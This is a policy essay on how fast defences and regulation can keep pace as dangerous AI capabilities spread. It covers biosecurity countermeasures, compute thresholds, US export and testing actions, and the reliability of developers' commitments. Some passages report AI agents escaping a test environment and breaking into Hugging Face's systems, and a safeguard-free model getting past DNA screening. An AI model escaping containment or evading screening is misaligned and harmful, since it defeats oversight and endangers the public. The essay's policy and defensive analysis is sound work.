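A software company can write a patch once and copy it to a billion machines at almost no cost, but people stay vulnerable to a new pathogen until enough vaccine, medicine or protective equipment has been manufactured and delivered. A head start like the one Project Glasswing gave defenders would therefore achieve much less in biology, even with an equally strong model.

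Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, almost 11 months after the genome's publication. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A better AI model might improve a vaccine's design or help a factory run well, but it can't do much to shorten the months of trials needed to show whether the vaccine protects people.

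Finding a weakness also helps defenders less in biology than in software. A programmer who finds a flaw in a browser can remove it, but a scientist who discovers how a disease could become more dangerous can't change everyone's immune system, and publishing the discovery might help an attacker. Most of the preparation therefore has to be physical and has to start early.

### How much current models help

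OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gave GPT-5 this rating in August 2025, a month after ChatGPT agent received it. Both ratings were precautions, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the cheapest.

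*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the research group SecureBio, found that the strongest of the three models outscored every human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge. With its safeguards on, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90%.

Models also help novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices. Those who could use 2025 models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

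In a real laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the main sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

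Researchers have published less about open-weight models. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that this version still fell short of its High capability threshold. Newer open-weight models are much stronger, and Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If general scores are a fair guide, anyone has been able to download a model about as helpful in biology as GPT-5 since April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. General scores may be a poor guide, because a developer can leave sensitive biology out of the training data. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of a recent open-weight model.

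Developers of closed models can at least watch for misuse. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked five cases of worrying biological research by scientists using Claude. No law required it to block them. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) points out that this kind of detection is impossible once people can run a capable model on their own hardware.

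### Whether skill and materials are the real obstacles

Sceptics think attackers were never held back by a lack of information. Laboratory work depends on materials, equipment and *tacit knowledge*, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. The laboratory trial also seems to support the sceptics, since models that did well on written tests did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished.

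A later analysis weakens that evidence. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that only 29 people using AI had a workable plan for one of the tasks, not 56 as the original results implied. Twelve carried it out, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41% rather than 21%. Many of those without a workable plan had followed bad advice from a model, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Some of the 29 were probably better at laboratory work to begin with, but a lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

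In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They estimate that people learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but take years to develop the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think misuse may require only the basic skills. The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that this view is too pessimistic, or at least was in the 1990s.

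Models still have important weaknesses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI and found that it struggled to come up with new kinds of biological threat. OpenAI also had the model run a simulated laboratory through the equivalent of several weeks of work, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be alarming. If models could operate real automated laboratories well, a user's lack of manual skill would matter much less.

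The sceptical view is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rest on written tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from measuring actual danger. But the sceptical view does not justify delaying defences, because if a lack of materials is holding attackers back, controlling the sale of those materials becomes more important.

### Screening DNA orders

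Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Some of these companies screen their orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Others skip screening to save money, which, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes, puts the companies that do screen at a disadvantage.

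The White House published its first screening framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

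The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many older machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.

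Privately funded buyers are a bigger gap. NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers early in its next term, which begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules wouldn't exist before 2028. One candidate for that legislation is a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, which *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

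An American law wouldn't bind suppliers that sell only elsewhere. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, so the practice could spread without diplomacy.

Screening doesn't require any action by AI developers, though they can help test it. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards usually got past one commercial screening program by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The ordinary version refused to try. NIST plans to test screening software against this kind of attack but may not get enough money to do so.

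### Detecting an outbreak early

Most wastewater programmes look for specific known pathogens. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, then search it for known dangers, signs of genetic engineering, or any unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. This can reveal a new disease before doctors recognise it.

Even a few weeks' warning can be very valuable. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means the response starts with a sixteenth as many infections. But health officials have to trust the alarm enough to act on it, and masks, tests and hospital beds have to be ready.

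The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020 and had more than 1,000 sites by 2023. Adding broad sequencing at existing sites should be quicker than building a new network, but laboratories still need equipment, staff and steady funding. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines how existing monitoring systems failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) concludes that the American system still can't detect or respond to some classes of threat.

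Health agencies, laboratories and water utilities would have to do this work. AI could help them pick out unusual sequences, and an agency could use an open-weight model for this, so it wouldn't depend on a frontier developer's cooperation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such defensive uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

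### Protective equipment

A good respirator filters out airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the pathogen. Among biological defences, it is the closest equivalent to a software patch that works in advance, but factories have to make one for each person.

When COVID-19 arrived, the United States' national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. In March 2020 the health department said it would buy 500 million over 18 months, a seventh of the estimated need.

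Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make it easier to protect essential workers. A country that gave ten million workers a new disposable mask for each of 180 shifts would need 1.8 billion masks, which would take 18 months to make at 100 million a month. With reusable respirators, it would need only ten million, plus spare filters. Making those at the same rate would take days, but few factories produce reusable respirators, and a realistic programme would take longer.

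Governments, hospitals and employers can buy this equipment without a new law or a scientific breakthrough, and without knowing which threat will come first. This defence depends less on AI developers than the other three do, and it would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Vaccines and treatments

Nobody can finish a vaccine against an unknown pathogen before an attack, but governments can prepare factories, trial networks, and *broad-spectrum* vaccines and drugs, which target features shared by a whole family of viruses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That would be less than a third of the time it took in 2020, but people would still need other protection until they got a dose.

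The US government has backed some vaccine research and cut back on other research. In May 2025 the health department announced a $500 million programme for universal vaccines, with trials of an influenza vaccine planned for 2026 and approval for 2029. Three months later it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest to develop in 2020. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, because screening can only be one of many defences.

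Drug companies, regulators and public funders control most of this work. Frontier models could help choose targets and design molecules, so giving vaccine researchers early access would be worthwhile. But it would save little time overall if the researchers then had to wait for a trial site or a factory.

### Which defences could be ready in time

Nobody has measured the lag in biology directly. Open-weight models trail by about six to eight months in general ability, so the table uses that as a rough guide.

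| Defence | Indication of the time needed | Who must act | Could it finish within six to eight months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for federally funded buyers | 41 months from the first framework to full effect | White House, NIST, suppliers | No, though a supplier can start voluntarily |
| DNA screening for all American sales | 2028 at the earliest | Congress, Commerce Department, suppliers | No |
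| National wastewater sequencing | Two to three years for the existing, simpler network | Health agencies, laboratories, utilities | Only at some existing sites |
| Protective equipment | 18 months for the order planned in 2020 | Governments, hospitals, manufacturers | Partly, starting with the workers most at risk |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines | About four years under the plan announced in 2025 | Health agencies, drug companies, regulators | No |

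Work on DNA screening began late. The White House published the first framework 15 months before GPT-5 came out, and Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5's general score eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. In the inequality for countermeasures, *s* + *l* was therefore just under 24 months, while *p*, the time from the first framework to the screening rules taking full effect, is 41 months. If Kimi K2.6 is as helpful as GPT-5 in biology, the rules will take full effect about a year and a half too late for that level of ability. Officials would have had to start in late 2022 to finish on time.

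Keeping strong models closed for another six months would barely affect most of these projects. Hospitals could use the time to buy respirators, but it wouldn't be long enough to develop a vaccine or pass a screening law. The extra time is more useful if the slow projects already have government funding and are nearly complete.

Defensive work that starts now could still be finished in time for abilities that models don't yet have, such as inventing new biological threats or running a laboratory unaided. If another defence takes 41 months from December 2026, it will be ready in May 2030. If an ability spreads eight months after a closed model first gains it, the defence will be in time only if no closed model gains the ability before September 2029.

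## Laws and public institutions built around a few developers

Laws on AI models can take almost as long to put in place as rules on DNA screening. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and officials began enforcing its rules for the most capable models 32 months later. By then many more companies could train a model large enough to fall under those rules, and much smaller models had gained abilities that only the largest had in 2023.

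### Thresholds of training computation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

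Erben and colleagues give several reasons for counting computation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company could help verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that in practice, regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves.

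### More models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because large training runs get cheaper and developers have been raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, in just under six years a training run of 10^26 operations will cost what a run of 10^25 costs now.

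*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the Commission's study, found that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 operations, though a handful of others probably had too. By April 2025, about 30 models had. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected these counts to the end of 2028. They estimated how much computing power the world would devote to AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

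| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models, so they probably undercount less famous ones. But some models above a threshold fall outside the law because they are available only in China.

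Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026, so it's hard to check the forecasts directly. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, includes 33 models above 10^25 operations from a dozen developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded that threshold. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative, because many developers no longer publish the details.

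The partial evidence from 2026 fits the forecasts. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Epoch AI's November figures show that the computation used to train frontier models has grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than Epoch's forecast assumed, though this average could hide a slowdown in 2026.

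A regulator supervising 165 models has less time for each than one supervising five. Companies well behind the frontier also must carry out duties that legislators designed for the leaders.

### Dangerous abilities below the line

The same threshold can miss the models that legislators were worried about. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and the computation needed to reproduce that ability falls threefold a year, about the rate of recent shared progress. A new model with that ability could fall below California's threshold after about 18 months and below the European one after three and a half years.

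Developers can also add abilities that a count of training operations doesn't measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists techniques that could produce a frontier-level model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, and letting a model do more computation while it answers. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses after training.

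Specialised models are another gap. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because the Act allows a decision based on a model's capabilities or impact. An internal document from early 2026 put the criteria for designating models among the Commission's lower priorities, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). A review of the computation threshold was among the higher ones, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

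### Moving the threshold or testing for the ability

Erben and colleagues recommend using training computation to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a particular ability over time. A threshold at a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run would roughly do this. It would keep the number of models above it steady and direct officials towards the newest ones, whose abilities nobody fully understands yet.

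But a threshold that rises with the largest training run would stop covering a fixed capability even sooner. In the example above, if the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises while the computation needed for the dangerous capability falls, so a model with that capability could fall below the threshold after about ten months. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as some experts recommend, would also shorten the time that the law covers a given capability, from three and a half years to 18 months.

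A rule could instead depend on what a model can do in a test, such as build a working exploit. It would then cover a small model with the dangerous ability and leave out a large one without it. But nobody knows the result until the developer has trained the model, and a weak test may miss what a skilled user could get the model to do.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the European definition of high-impact capabilities covers those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading of that definition, a model that qualified in 2026 might not qualify in 2028, although it could still write the same exploits.

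Regulators would do better to use a fairly low computation threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the test results to decide what else those developers must do. This would cover most large general-purpose models without imposing every duty on every developer. Regulators would still need a separate way to find small specialised models like ESM3. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the testing has to happen before publication, because no duty imposed later can remove the copies.

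### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators could avoid some bad thresholds by waiting until they understood the technology better. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the drawback of waiting. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions a royal commission that studied the motor car early in the twentieth century and thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

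Waiting to regulate AI models can make control impossible as well as expensive, because a developer can't recall published weights. That is a reason to legislate early, but a hasty rule may target a problem that later proves minor.

The European thresholds show how this can happen. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that legislators originally built the Act around AI systems and their uses, regardless of the underlying technology. Then ChatGPT became popular during the negotiations, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on training computation. Nine months after the final agreement, OpenAI's o1-preview showed how much better a model could perform by working through a problem before answering, an improvement that measures of training computation largely miss. Erben and colleagues say their own advice would probably have been different had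 they written a year earlier.

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, but the Commission has been slow to do so. The Act has no formula that would adjust the figure automatically. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, and in September *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10^25.

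Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For AI, this favours a law that states its purpose, lets a regulator set the thresholds and sets a date by which the regulator must review them. Officials would then at least have to defend keeping an old threshold, though a new one wouldn't necessarily be better, since companies that want fewer duties will lobby over it.

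Legislators can also compare results when laws differ from place to place. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode them before anyone had compared their results, a mistake in the federal rule would apply nationwide and be harder to notice.

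### The American interventions of June 2026

The US government defined dangerous models by capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use those tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

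Ten days later the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Both models were available again on 1 July.

OpenAI's newest models got similar treatment without a formal order. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed so that it could release the model more widely sooner, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

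These interventions were fast, which matters when a capability may spread within months. But a developer can't plan for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of decisions about particular companies without clear rules. The European Commission's procedural rules require it to give a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. That takes longer, but it lets the developer see the accusations and dispute them.

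Better preparation could have made the American response both fast and predictable. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS. Khan may be inclined to criticise the current administration, but the timing supports his complaint, because the government restricted Anthropic's models seven weeks before its own framework was due.

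### Published weights and foreign developers

The controls worked on Anthropic because it is an American company that could cut off its own users. The government could also order an American company not to publish new weights, although a court might block the order. Once the weights are public, officials can do little more than pressure hosting companies and large businesses.

They have even less power over foreign developers. No American order could have withdrawn GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in the same month as the action against Anthropic. The United States can restrict chip exports to China, but this works slowly. It can also punish American companies that host Chinese models, but the weights remain in circulation.

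European law applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The Commission could fine such a company or demand that it withdraw a model. These penalties give developers that want European customers a reason to cooperate, but they put little pressure on a developer that earns nothing in Europe.

Restricting domestic companies also has bigger drawbacks once foreign ones have caught up. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. Customers of a restricted company have to wait if no rival has a comparable model, but they can switch once one does. The government then loses both the protection it wanted and some of its influence over which models people use.

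### Testing Kimi K3 without control over its release

Officials can still learn what a foreign model can do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the model between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

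One test asked K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious result an exploit can achieve. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 did better on the simulated company network that AISI had used earlier in the month. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

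Defenders therefore had useful information from a source with nothing to sell four days before the weights were due. Anyone would soon be able to download a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if given a way in. But it was still poor at building the most dangerous browser exploits, so a small company with a neglected network had more reason to worry than a browser maker.

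The assessment's overall hacking score for K3 rests on a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the testers run only some of their evaluations. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison measures what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Four days is enough time to warn people but not to fix many networks.

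One of these limits was that testers depended on Moonshot's servers. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, which ended that dependence. AISI had already said it would run its standard tests on K3 once the weights were available. CAISI had also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 earlier.

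### What still works when many developers have the capability

Early government access to models depends on developers agreeing to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. Through these agreements, officials can learn early about abilities that only those companies' models have. The agreements lose most of their value for a given ability once a comparable open-weight model is public.

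Independent testing doesn't lose its purpose in the same way, though it gets more expensive as the number of models grows. An institute will have to choose which to test, and a model's likely abilities and number of users are probably better guides than the size of its developer. Its staff and simulated networks remain useful whichever company is ahead.

Incident reporting can also keep working after capabilities spread, depending on who has to report. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report, but developers that publish their weights usually can't see what people do with the copies. Hospitals, banks and power companies know when someone has attacked them, even if they can't tell which model the attacker used. Japan's regulator could see the rise in October because it counted reports of breaches.

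The EU's AI Office has started to collect information from other sources too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, another for complaints from the public, and a third for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These companies may notice problems with an open-weight model that its developer never hears about. The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts to help with enforcement.

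Parts of the American order would also remain useful after hacking abilities spread, whether an attacker runs an American model or a Chinese one. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritize patches. Project Glasswing had trouble with these tasks. The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

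Rules about how people use AI also depend less on who trained the model. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The EU therefore began by enforcing the rules that depend more on a small number of developers. The delayed rules will apply to a company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals, even if it built the tool on weights anyone can download, but they won't stop a criminal.

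## Which commitments stay binding when many developers can do the same

Laws cover only some of the developers that can train a dangerous model, so governments also depend on developers' voluntary promises. A promise to withhold a dangerous ability protects the public only if every developer that has the ability withholds it, because one published model gives it to everyone.

Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping such a promise, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers, falls below half at 14, and is 36% with 20. For 20 developers to be as reliable together as three, each would need a 99.2% chance of keeping it.

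A single unreliable developer matters more than the developers' average reliability. If a fourth developer with even odds of keeping the promise joins three reliable ones, the chance that all of them keep it drops from 86% to 43%. Adding 13 or 14 reliable developers would have about the same effect. Promises also have to last, and if each developer has a 95% chance of keeping the promise for one year, three developers have only a 46% chance of all keeping it for five years.

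### Why a well-meaning developer might release

A developer doesn't have to be greedy or careless to publish something dangerous. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine N agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action, such as publishing a discovery, whose true value nobody knows. Each estimates the value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one agent acts is:

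P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, so each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that somebody takes the harmful action is then 40% with three agents, about 50% with four and 97% with 20. This happens even though the estimates are unbiased and most agents judge correctly, because the most optimistic agent determines the outcome.

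One remedy is for each agent to require a margin of safety before acting. In a version of the model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and each of four agents only if its estimate is above 1. Agents can also share their evidence or let one person or institution decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though they don't recommend it.

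The unilateralist's curse applies only to harmful actions. Saxe believes that publishing stronger American open-weight models would do more good than harm. If so, having more developers makes it more likely that one of them will provide that benefit. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

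Both calculations also assume that developers decide independently, which isn't quite true. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers agents who learn from what others have chosen not to do. Z.ai, for example, could see that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted models with strong hacking abilities, and might have concluded that its own estimate of the danger was too low. But both companies make money from closed models, so a rival may attribute their caution to commercial motives.

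Developers also share sources of error. If they all rely on the same test and it misses a danger, they may all release their models, whether there are three developers or 20. Shared pressure can also help. If one law or government made all developers keep the promise or break it together, the chance that all of them kept it would stay at 95% however many there were. Competition can make each developer less reliable. If each one's reliability fell from 95% to 90% as their number grew from three to 20, and they acted independently, the chance that all of them kept the promise would be only 12%.

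### What a developer gains by defecting

A commitment may rest on goodwill, reciprocity, law, the demands of customers or insurers, or a physical or technical fact that the developer can't easily change. The table shows what a developer would gain by breaking each kind of commitment once its rivals have the capability.

| What holds the commitment in place | Example | Gain from breaking it once rivals have the capability |
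|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Keeping a hacking model from the public | New customers, with little extra harm to feel guilty about |
| Reciprocity | Delaying a model as long as rivals delay theirs | A temporary lead, or an end to falling behind if a rival has already defected |
| Law | Testing a large model and reporting serious incidents | Lower costs, minus the expected penalty |
| Customers or insurers | Passing a security audit that a hospital requires | Lower costs, minus the sales it loses to rivals |
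| Physical or technical fact | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a server | Very little until it has replaced the hardware |

Goodwill is less likely to hold a company to a promise to withhold a model once other developers have similar ones, even if the company cares only about safety. By then, withholding the model prevents very little harm and gives up revenue that could have paid for safety research, so people inside the company can sincerely argue that breaking the promise is the responsible thing to do.

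Reciprocity works best among a few developers that can watch one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. If the risk is high enough, the firms won't race forever, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The same paper cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry splits into more companies, more of a fixed pool of resources goes towards speed. Cheating is therefore harder to detect and more tempting when there are more developers.

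Legal duties hold up better than voluntary commitments when rivals catch up, because the fine for breaking them stays the same. But a company whose rivals have caught up has a better argument for an exemption, and officials may agree. The EU's code of practice, for instance, exempts developers from securing a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

Competition can strengthen a commitment that buyers benefit from and can check. A hospital that wants a model free of tampering has more choice with 20 suppliers than with three. But the buyer of a coding assistant gains nothing when the supplier refuses to help criminals attack other companies. An insurer might care about those attacks if courts held the developer liable for them, as Hendrycks and his co-authors would like.

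Commitments are most reliable when they rest on technical facts, but few can. Once Anthropic has published the hash of a vulnerability report, it can't change the report without anyone noticing. A developer that leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data can't restore the missing skill just by changing its policy, but it can train the model further, and so can anyone else who has the weights. Publishing a model's weights is also a commitment of this kind, since Moonshot can't later withhold Kimi K3.1 Pro.

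### Withholding a capability and controlling one's own conduct

Once one developer publishes a model with a given capability, other developers' promises to withhold that capability can't keep it from spreading, but promises about a developer's own conduct still help when some developers don't keep them. If 19 of 20 developers test their models in secure environments, they greatly reduce the chance that a model escapes during testing, even if the twentieth takes no precautions. Defenders also learn something from each incident report, even if some companies don't send any.

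OpenAI applied a promise of this kind in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions.

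Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week later, but OpenAI's precautions were still useful because they reduced the risk that somebody would steal Astra or that Astra would do damage during a test. A few weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts.

Promises about conduct can still become harder to keep, because a company that skips testing and security can release its model sooner. But the public continues to benefit from each company that does this work, even if others stop. If a government can persuade only 19 of 20 companies, it therefore gains more from having them test carefully than from having them withhold a capability that the twentieth has published.

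Some commitments both withhold an ability and produce information. When a developer blocks requests for exploits, it withholds an ability that the user may be able to get from an open-weight model. When it also records those requests and warns the likely victims, it produces information that nobody else has. A developer that stops blocking the requests should therefore still monitor them.

### Marginal-risk clauses

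By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that under some, the developer would delete a dangerous model's weights in certain circumstances, while under others it would only pause development. Some companies include a *marginal-risk clause*, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without them.

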